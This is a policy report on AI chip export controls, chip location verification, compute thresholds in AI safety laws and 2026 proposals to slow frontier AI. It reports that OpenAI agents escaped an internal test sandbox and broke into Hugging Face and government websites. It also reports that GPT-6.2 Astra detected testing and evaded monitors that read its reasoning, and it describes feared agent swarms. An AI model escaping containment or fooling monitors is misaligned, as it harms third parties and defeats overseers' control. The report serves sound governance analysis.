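The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave security reasons for the new limits: weapons, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. According to its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. It restrains Chinese developers wherever they rent American chips.

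Chinese developers may lose a lot if they can no longer rent chips abroad. Suppose a lab such as Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, rented half of its computing power abroad and lost access to it. If training methods became four times as efficient each year, the lab would reach a given capability about six months later. Smuggling may have saved Chinese developers two to seven months on average, so this delay is near the top of that range.

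For safety, though, rented chips have an advantage over smuggled ones, because the cloud company knows its customer and can see roughly how much computing power each job uses. Gomes warns that restrictions without a supervised alternative push users from auditable services to hidden ones. A Chinese developer that loses access to rented chips in Malaysia may train less, but it may also turn to smugglers or Huawei, and then no one outside China would know about the run. BIS could reduce that risk by approving rentals on the safety conditions that the H200 licences lacked, such as reports of large training runs.

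### How a chip can show where it is

On-site inspections are slow, and a buyer can move chips after the inspectors leave. Location verification would let a supplier check a chip over the internet, using the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It works in five steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret digital key inside each chip and keeps a matching public key.
2. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
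3. The chip uses its secret key to sign the number and sends the result back.
4. The server stops the timer and uses the public key to confirm that this particular chip signed this particular number. A recording of an earlier reply would fail, because each query contains a new number.
5. The server halves the time and multiplies it by the speed of the signal, which gives the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

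If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way. Light travels about 300,000 km a second in empty space, so the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of that speed, which gives a more realistic limit of 1,000 km. The chip is usually much closer than that, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs some time to sign.

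Suppose a server in Singapore queries a chip that its owner says is across the strait in Malaysia. Hainan, the nearest large Chinese territory, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, too far for a signal to make the round trip in 10 milliseconds. A valid reply within that time therefore shows that the chip is not in a Chinese data centre, though it does not identify the building or even the country. Replies to several servers would narrow the area down, because the chip has to be within the distance of each server that the reply time allows.

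Delay can only make a chip seem farther away, so a fast reply is much stronger evidence of its location than a slow one. A slow reply could come from a smuggled chip in Shanghai or from a properly located one on a congested network. If a chip doesn't reply at all, the owner may have sold it, stored it as a spare, or disconnected it from the internet for security. Near a border, even a fast reply may not show which side the chip is on. Hong Kong and Shenzhen, for example, are only a few dozen kilometres apart.

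Location checks work only if the secret key stays inside the chip, because another device with a copy of the key could answer in the chip's place. Even a perfect location check would not show who is using the chip or for what purpose. A chip that Moonshot rented in Malaysia would give the same reply as one that a Malaysian hospital used.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make such checks compulsory for exports. The version Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 would give the Commerce Department six months from enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export. It allows any suitable technique, so manufacturers could use features their chips already have. An exporter that learned that a chip had moved, reached an unauthorised user or been tampered with would have to tell BIS promptly.

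The bill also authorises the Commerce Department to verify who owns an exported chip and where it is, and to keep a record of both. The department would study further security features with the Defense Department and could later require those it found suitable. The rules would cover only exported chips, so an American developer could install a million chips in Texas without these checks.

Under such a law, BIS might have learned much earlier that something was wrong at Megaspeed. If the company's 136,000 chips had been set up to respond to queries every day, it would have been obvious within a week that 50,000 were not responding, and BIS could have asked about them while Megaspeed was still buying more. But investigators would still have had to find the missing chips, and chips already in China would have kept working, because the bill's location requirement does not give anyone the power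 to switch them off.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced a voluntary version, a monitoring program for data centres called Fleet Intelligence. It collects data on the power use, temperature and faults of a customer's chips, and can estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia says the software only reads data and cannot control a chip. Honest customers can use it to manage their machines and to prove to a regulator that their chips are where they should be. A smuggler's customers will not install it, so it would work as an enforcement tool only if suppliers made it a condition of sale and investigated chips that did not report.

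### Chips that could report what they are doing

An agreement to limit training would require information on what chips compute as well as where they are. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) compares 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware and finds that the tools a treaty would need most are the least developed. Cloud companies' billing records are available now, and software can already recognise AI training from patterns in power use and data traffic. It did so with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody in those tests was trying to hide the training.

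A meter on the chip could count the operations it performs. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for this, but they were designed to find faults, and someone who controls the chip's basic software can access them. One proposal would spread 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Each block would hold an allowance of computation that shrinks as the chip works, and the chip would need a new licence when the allowance ran out. Together the blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100.

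Another design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, puts a second processor next to the AI chip in a tamper-proof case. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how this processor could produce statements about the chip's work that outsiders can check. For example, a developer might prove that a training run stayed below 10^26 operations, without showing anyone its data or model. One drawback, Ansari notes, is that all traffic to and from the AI chip would pass through the second processor, and nobody has published how much this would slow the chip down.

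Time is the bigger problem. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop on-chip controls, and another four years to get them into enough chips. If the companies began in early 2027, the controls would become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035, after the critical developments that Amodei expects between 2026 and 2030. Someone who shares his forecast would have to rely on billing records, inspections and location checks, and on the possibility that government funding could speed up the other controls.

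### One tool for several motives

Location verification has supporters with all three motives, mainly because it requires so little of them. It does not stop any lawful sale or limit what anyone may train. It gives a security agency an easier way to find diverted chips, which officers and local police would otherwise have to trace. An official motivated by trade can approve more exports if buyers can prove that the chips stay put. A government motivated by safety has to know where the chips for large training runs are before it can limit those runs.

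Chip sellers are less certain to gain from tracking, because Nvidia still makes a sale when a chip is smuggled. At $25,000 each, 660,000 smuggled H100s would have brought suppliers $16.5 billion. Lawful buyers would have bought some of those chips anyway, but a manufacturer still has less reason than the government to find out whether a large customer is reselling them.

Senators who disagreed about AI still agreed about smuggling. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, saying that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" and that America must not lose. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence". But she said that, whatever people thought of regulation, she had not met an American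 who wanted China's military to use American AI.

Once the chips are where they should be, security and safety call for different checks. The security agency only needs to confirm that a cluster is in Malaysia or Texas and not in China. A safety regulator would also want to know what the cluster is training, in either place. It would want American chips on the register too, and the companies now building the largest clusters have much more to lose from that than from a check on exports.

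A security agency may prefer to keep its methods for checking chips secret and share the results with no one, since a smuggler who knows the method can prepare for it. A safety agreement between rivals fails under that secrecy. China would have no reason to believe American reports about American data centres if only Nvidia and BIS could see the measurements, and Washington would be no more willing to accept Huawei's word about Chinese data centres.

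### Back doors and the case for open designs

China raised this problem before any tracking law existed. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced plans to resume H20 sales, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain possible "back doors", hidden ways to access or control a chip. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features, and American experts who had described tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no evidence that the H20 had either capability. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches, and argued that building them in would help hackers and damage trust in American technology.

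The complaint was convenient for Beijing, which wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips and soon discouraged them from buying the H20 anyway. But the suspicion had some basis. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two US encryption standards. A chip buyer who remembers those cases will find it hard to trust a sealed security module on the manufacturer's word. A physical enclosure is even harder to check for deliberate flaws than a mathematical formula.

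Governments and manufacturers could also misuse these controls openly. Sastry and colleagues' warning about civil liberties applies more strongly to controls inside the chip, because the owner can't remove them without breaking the chip. A government that began by asking for a chip's location might later demand to know how it is used. A manufacturer could use the same system to see how customers run their machines, to block resale of used chips, or to disable features until the owner pays more. An American president could threaten to cut off an ally's data centres in a trade dispute.

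Supporters of these mechanisms answer that the designs should be open. If engineers anywhere can read the specification and the code, they can confirm that the module answers a location query and does nothing else. Aarne and Petrie point to open projects such as OpenTitan, which designs security chips, and seL4, a small operating system whose correctness can be checked mathematically. Rival countries could also design the module together and justify each choice to one another, which would make it much harder to hide a weakness.

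If governments don't trust each other enough even for that, Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two security processors in every device, one from each bloc. Both would process the same instructions, and the device would lock if their outputs differed, so neither bloc could use a back door in its own processor without the other noticing. They expect the cost to be tolerable if each layer of security is cheap compared with the AI chip. The blocs would still have to agree on a case to protect the mechanism that compares the outputs, perhaps one case inside another.

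Even if the design is sound, a factory could make compromised devices, so inspectors would also have to test finished ones. If they took apart one in every thousand devices at random, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, and a more than 99% chance with a batch of 5,000. This works well against a secret training cluster, which needs thousands of chips, but it is weak protection against the theft of a model, for which Aarne and Petrie think a single compromised device might be enough.

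Openness eases the fear that a mechanism has hidden functions more than the fear that a government will abuse the known ones. Other countries would object to a licensing system that let the US government switch off chips abroad, even if they could inspect it. Aarne and Petrie see the same danger in letting one bloc make the other's security processors, because the maker could use the licensing function to restrict the other bloc's chips. A mechanism that only reports is much easier to accept, since it gives no foreign government control over the chips. But the chips keep running after a violation, so the other side would have to notice the report, decide that it was true and respond before the training run finished.

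## Compute thresholds in AI safety laws

American export controls left American developers free to train any model. Several safety laws do apply to domestic companies. They usually set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a company has to test, plan and report. None of the laws limits how much compute a company may use.

### Four laws and what became of them

| Law | Threshold (operations) | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
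|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about training runs, the security of weights and the results of safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, test and secure the model, report serious incidents | In force |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Publish safety information and report serious incidents, with extra duties for companies with revenue above $500 million | In force |
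| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

President Biden's 2023 order cited the danger that AI would help people make biological and other weapons or carry out cyberattacks. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Three days later he signed an order about removing barriers to innovation and sustaining American "global AI dominance", which attributes the repeal to trade and security. Ansari treats Biden's order as a precedent showing that a government can run a reporting system based on compute. The precedent is weak because the order lasted less than fifteen months and BIS never finished the rule that would have made the reports regular.

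The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. The developer can contest this presumption, and the European Commission can designate an equally capable model that was trained with less compute. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, largely to ease the burden on European business. The proposal did not change the duties tied to the 10^25 threshold.

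California passed an AI safety law on its second attempt. The first, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, it would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. Eight of the state's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", and he vetoed it in September 2024. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his explanation that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

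A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold but no audits or shutdown requirement, so the threshold was probably not his main objection to the first bill. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53 too. The trade motive shaped the contents of SB 53, but the law's stated purpose is much closer to the safety motive than anything in the export controls. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) quotes the legislature's concern about catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", including loss of control.

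New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after lawmakers had agreed to amendments that dropped the ban, cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million and brought the law close to California's. She said she wanted a common standard for the leading technology states, and the industry had lobbied hard for a weaker law. Illinois followed with its own law in 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

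### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, but nobody can predict with the same confidence what the finished model will be able to do. Training an ordinary language model takes about six operations for each weight and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations (6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion). Its developer would know months ahead that the EU's extra duties will apply and California's will not.

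Compute thresholds also spare small developers. At 40% of top speed, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100 chip-hours, which would cost $140 million at $2 an hour, so no university laboratory will do one by accident. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state laws, explains that SB 53 also considers revenue. Compute determines which models are "frontier models", and a developer of such models is "large" and has fuller duties if its annual revenue is above $500 million. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that a developer that meets only the compute threshold must publish only a high-level report, and that the bill sets no particular standard for what developers disclose.

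*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) offers a less flattering explanation for these thresholds. Research in the late 2010s and early 2020s showed that language models improve predictably as developers add compute, so compute began to look like a single measure of how advanced a model was. Officials also already knew how to set numerical limits and license shipments. A developer's intentions and a model's eventual uses are much harder to measure, so they dropped out of the rules.

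Ansari points out that neither the EU nor the United States set up an independent way to check the compute figures developers report. A developer might also stay under a threshold by distilling a larger model, fine-tuning an existing one, or splitting a run between places that report separately. Lawmakers anticipated some of these workarounds. SB 53 counts the original run plus later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good answers), and the EU also counts the compute a developer uses to generate artificial training data.

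### The case against the proxy

Gupta and Reddie use "LLM (large language model) mirage" for the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much compute went into building it. They argue that American officials began with real worries about weapons and cyberattacks but never defined the harm they wanted to prevent. In this account, officials regulated compute because they could measure it, and limiting compute gradually became the aim.

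Some very dangerous AI systems fall far below any frontier compute threshold. Ukraine's military uses models with millions of weights, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on devices roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. Gupta and Reddie also describe Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find the radars and missile parts on American and allied destroyers.

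These examples count more against export controls, which have a military purpose, than against a law like SB 53, which was not meant to stop armies from building targeting software. SB 53 covers general-purpose models because nobody can list in advance everything they might do. Compute thresholds are harder to defend for biological models. To address this, the 2023 order set a threshold for those models a thousand times lower than its general one, but AlphaFold 2 used fewer than 10^23 operations and would have fallen below even that.

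The two authors also blame the missing definition for the policy reversals of 2025. Because no one had specified what "weaponisation" meant, officials did not have to show that the danger had passed before repealing the Diffusion Framework or selling H200s to China. The two authors propose defining weaponisation as the intentional use, or the immediate capability, of an AI system to cause harm, gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or materially help with either. A clear definition would make a reversal harder to justify, but California's experience suggests it would not prevent one. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk quite precisely, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, but lobbyists still weakened the law.

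Training compute also excludes the compute used to run a model. Suppose a model finds a working cyberattack in 1% of its attempts, and the attacker can tell which attempt has worked. If the attacker makes 300 independent attempts instead of one, the chance of at least one success rises from 1% to 95% (1 − 0.99^300), while the model's training compute stays the same.

Something similar happened in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (models acting by themselves towards a goal) escaped from an internal test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack. A law can still use training compute to decide whom it covers, then regulate how they run their models. SB 53 does this to a small extent by requiring large developers to assess the risks of using their models internally.

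Defenders of thresholds mostly reply that compute is a filter. A dangerous model below the threshold gets no scrutiny, which is worse than making the developer of a harmless model above it spend some time on reports. That is a reason to set the threshold low. Gupta and Reddie would answer that large companies can easily handle the paperwork while small laboratories often cannot, and that the companies with the most infrastructure end up deciding what evidence regulators see. A revenue floor like California's addresses the burden on small laboratories but not the large companies' control over evidence.

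A compute threshold used as a filter still has to catch the models it was meant to catch. Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that it would, because the few developers with the most chips would produce the most capable models at any time. Figures to test this argument were available by the end of 2026.

### Frontier models below 10^26

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26, even if it did nothing to slow its own research, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A forum post by backslashN, in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), reports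 that Anthropic clarified that the figures include reinforcement learning, so they don't omit a large second stage of training.

In March 2025 Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger. The programmer Willison (2025) quoted Mollick's note on his blog.

The consequences under SB 53 depend on the difference between a model and its developer. A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has trained, or begun to train, one model above 10^26 operations. Kaplan's "most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir_Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models are above the line. If so, Anthropic is a large frontier developer, but many of its models are not frontier models. The duties, which Morrison Foerster (2025) set out, mostly concern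 frontier models:

| SB 53 duty | Who owes it | Does it cover a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and review it every year | Large frontier developers | No, though the company still needs a framework for its larger models |
| Publish a report when releasing a model | All frontier developers | No |
| Send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months | Large frontier developers | No |
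| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | All frontier developers | No |

So Anthropic could train the world's best model with half the threshold amount of compute and release it without California requiring a report. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, so the gap matters less in its case. It matters more for a rival that has never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. That company would not count as a frontier developer, so it would have no duties under these provisions, even with $5 billion in revenue and a model as good as Anthropic's.

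The EU would still cover both companies' models, because 5 × 10^25 is five times its threshold. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 because training runs had been growing quickly. If the Commission had followed that advice, the Act's presumption would now miss the same Claude models that SB 53 misses.

### How quickly a fixed threshold loses its force

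*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that training methods become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 ÷ 6 after one year and 10^26 ÷ 36 after two. The table compares this with the fourfold rate that Amodei gave in early 2025. The last two columns use the sixfold rate, chips running at 40% of top speed and a constant price of $2 per chip-hour.

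| Years from now | Operations needed (sixfold) | Operations needed (fourfold) | Time on 1,000 H100s | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 8 years | $140 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 16 months | $23 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 12 weeks | $3.9 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 2 weeks | $650,000 |

At the sixfold rate, two years from now a well-funded start-up could train a model that only the richest companies can train today. The same decline would make a training run easier to hide from the inspectors of a future treaty.

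The real rate could be higher or lower. 机器之心 reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed how well OpenAI's models predict text after the first stage of training. Since early 2026 the models' prediction error had been falling about four to ten times faster than before, but scores on a broad index of capability had not accelerated nearly as much. Nesov guesses that new methods in 2026 made a given amount of compute about three times as effective. On his figures, Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and a developer with the new methods could match it with 10^26, the threshold at which SB 53 starts to apply. The estimates also assume that better methods spread, but a company that keeps its methods secret delays everyone else, at least until someone rediscovers them.

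Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers use huge amounts of it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning. Heim and colleagues' argument may therefore still hold for a company's total stock of chips, even though it has failed for single training runs.

### Lower lines, capability tests and duties on companies

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has called since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. A tenfold cut would offset about 15 months of progress at the sixfold rate, or about 20 months at the fourfold rate. After that, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold again. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law, but California's Department of Technology can only recommend a change to the legislature.

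A law could instead lower the threshold automatically, for example by a factor of six every year. A threshold that began at 10^25 would fall to 2.8 × 10^23 after two years, and a training run of that size would cost about $400,000. The threshold would then no longer exempt small developers, so the law would have to rely on a revenue floor alone to exempt them. That floor would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

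Capability tests directly assess the dangers that the law is meant to address. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that independent testers examine each model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that would speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Compute would only determine which models get tested, but a frontier model trained with less compute than the threshold would still go untested. The EU's power to designate such models is one way to address this gap, provided that someone notices them.

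Testing also comes late, because it requires a model to test. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face did so during the company's own evaluation, one of them before its release. A model may also show little ability in a test only because the testers did not try hard enough to bring it out. Gupta and Reddie want continually updated tests in which examiners try to bring out dangerous abilities, and they warn that industry-funded tests can become "transparency theater". OpenAI and Anthropic have also discussed limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers can measure it before the later stages of training.

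The other option is to attach duties to companies. A law would apply to companies above a certain size, measured by revenue, research spending or total compute, and cover all their capable models, including those they use only internally. A company with the equivalent of 500,000 H100s running at 40% of top speed performs about 6 × 10^27 operations a year. That is more than sixty times the SB 53 threshold, even if no single training run comes close to it. The 2023 executive order's separate threshold for clusters, equal to about 100,000 H100s, was a rule of this kind and would have become outdated much more slowly than its threshold for models.

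A lower compute threshold would not have made the Hugging Face attack reportable, which is another argument for regulating companies' conduct more broadly. SB 53 exempts what a model does during a safety evaluation, and KQED reports that the duty to notify the state otherwise covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. A state official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" of harm for a report. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. The public could not easily find out, because the California Legislature exempted incident reports and risk assessments from the state's public records law. The maximum fine for a large developer, which the law firm O'Melveny puts at $1 million per violation, is very little for a company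 with revenue in the billions.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California that August to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that the company defined the new reportable incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition in effect describes the attack OpenAI had already disclosed.

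Newsom's administration went further in November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out recommendations for state standards that all AI companies must follow, independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and power to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its successors. Two years after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom was backing outside checks and a shutdown power much like the bill's. These are still proposals, and the same industry will lobby over the bills that follow.

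Covering "all AI companies" also abandons the original purpose of a threshold, which was to leave small developers alone. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. A sensible rule would apply the basic standards to everyone and require continuous testing only of companies with very large total compute or revenue. Even that rule would miss a small team that removes the safeguards from a powerful published model, since doing so takes little compute and no revenue.

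## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI

None of the AI safety laws in force in 2026 limits how fast a company may improve its models. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay asking for such a limit, and the heads of three rival companies endorsed it the same day. He proposed using America's lead over China to make room for the slowdown, as he had suggested in early 2025. The subsequent actions of companies and officials are the best evidence so far on whether anyone will use a lead that chip controls helped create to proceed more cautiously.

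### What Amodei proposed

Three days before the essay, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had worked there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Smith's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) reproduces the post in which Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

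Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two other reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which he took as a warning to the whole industry. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents that was more capable but no better behaved could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about control, but that researchers could learn a great deal from current models.

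He called his plan "pacing the frontier", and it has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult without government support.
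3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Amodei's plan keeps the chip controls and ties them to the slowdown. It says American companies' pacing should be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian regimes (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If they slow down by more than that, Amodei argued, Chinese projects will pull ahead, take the risks that American companies were avoiding, and perhaps gain military dominance. He therefore wanted to stop sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on distillation.

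In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing in general. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, describes the speed limit as a waiting period. A company that trained a model better than any previous one would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research.

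The effect of a waiting period depends on how much the new model would have helped. Suppose the period is 30 days and the new model makes research 50% faster than the old one. In those 30 days, researchers using the old model would do work that would have taken 20 days with the new one, so they would lose 10 days. If the new model made research three times as fast, they would lose 20. The delay is therefore small while AI helps only a little, and it grows as self-improvement speeds up.

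### How much slowdown a lead can buy

If both countries normally progress at the same speed, American developers who run at half speed for a year make six months of progress while China makes twelve, so their lead shrinks by six months. In general, running at a fraction f of full speed for a time T shortens the lead by (1 − f)T.

Each month by which American developers delay a dangerous capability by slowing down uses up a month of their lead, whatever speed they choose. If the capability is a year away at full speed, they reach it after two years at half speed, which is twelve months late and uses (1 − 0.5) × 24 = 12 months of lead. At three-quarter speed, they reach it four months late and use four months of lead.

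Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. By this arithmetic, a delay that long requires a lead of one to two years. Anthropic had put the lead at several months or more, and hoped for 12 to 24 months only by 2028. Amodei now wanted to use more of the lead than the six months he had suggested in 2025, though the lead was probably shorter than the two years he had then imagined.

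If the rival runs at r times its usual speed, the slowdown uses up (r − f)T of the lead. If the government requires a minimum lead m out of a total lead L, the slowdown can last at most (L − m)/(r − f). The table applies this to a six-month lead, with American developers running at half speed.

| Rival's speed | Lead kept in reserve | How long half speed can last | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
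| Normal | None | 12 months | 6 months |
| Normal | 3 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 25% faster | None | 8 months | 4 months |
| 25% faster | 3 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 20% slower | 3 months | 10 months | 5 months |

The last row shows that if chip controls held Chinese progress to 80% of its normal speed, American companies could also run at 80% indefinitely without losing any of their lead. Chip sales to China reduce the lead that Amodei wants to use for safety. On the upper estimate given earlier, a full licence for 100,000 H200s could bring one Chinese developer's progress forward by about fourteen months, which is more than the lead American companies would lose in two years at half speed.

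However, the two countries may no longer progress at the same speed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. If Chinese developers had not sped up, American companies could halve their speed without losing ground to them. But Chinese developers also use AI in their research, so they may have sped up too. They also learn from American models, so an American slowdown might slow them by giving them fewer new models to copy.

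*Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Amodei's forecast that his measures would widen the American lead significantly "over the next 3-5 years". He feared a catastrophic swarm within 6 to 12 months. Tighter controls might therefore widen the lead enough to allow more caution in 2029, but any slowdown in 2027 would have to use up some of the lead that already exists.

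### How long the companies slowed down

*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the day the essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay without making similar commitments. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) also lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft as a supporter, and reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier. Nvidia has an obvious interest, since developers who slow down may buy fewer chips.

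OpenAI took the most visible step on 25 September, when it paused training of its most capable models after disclosures that its agents had got into outside systems, including government websites. Three days later it announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. But in mid-November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the new model showed more signs of knowing when testers were evaluating it and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI may have fixed what worried it about the earlier model, but it released the new one before monitoring had caught up.

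According to Faisal, Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by six weeks in late November, citing the danger of self-improvement. Even if all progress at the company had stopped, the delay would have used only six weeks of lead. Progress continued because researchers could still improve their methods and do reinforcement learning on existing models.

OpenAI and Anthropic did pause, and both gave up something to do so. But the pauses were short compared with the year or two Amodei had asked for, and each company chose when its own would end. The two companies are each other's closest rivals, and neither can stop for long while the other continues. That rivalry, rather than the lead over China, is probably why the pauses were short.

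An agreement between the companies would solve that problem but might be illegal. Four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action in September, alleging that the developers had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse". The suspicion is reasonable, since competitors who agree to compete less usually gain at their customers' expense. But without an exemption or a law, each company can only slow down alone and hope the others follow.

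### What the government did

President Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" in early September. On 19 September he announced an "AI Force" and a future AI czar, and promised that his administration would "not in any way hinder or stifle the Growth of this incredible Industry". Lau and colleagues report that in the same month Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

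Ten days after that promise, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to set up internal controls and oversight teams, hire independent auditors, and let an independent committee review the auditors' findings. The accord is voluntary and resembles Amodei's first step. Auditors might notice a company breaking its own rules, but none of the commitments limits how fast anyone may train AI models.

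The government can stop American models when it wants to. Parekh recalls that in June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. By September it was letting the companies set the pace of development.

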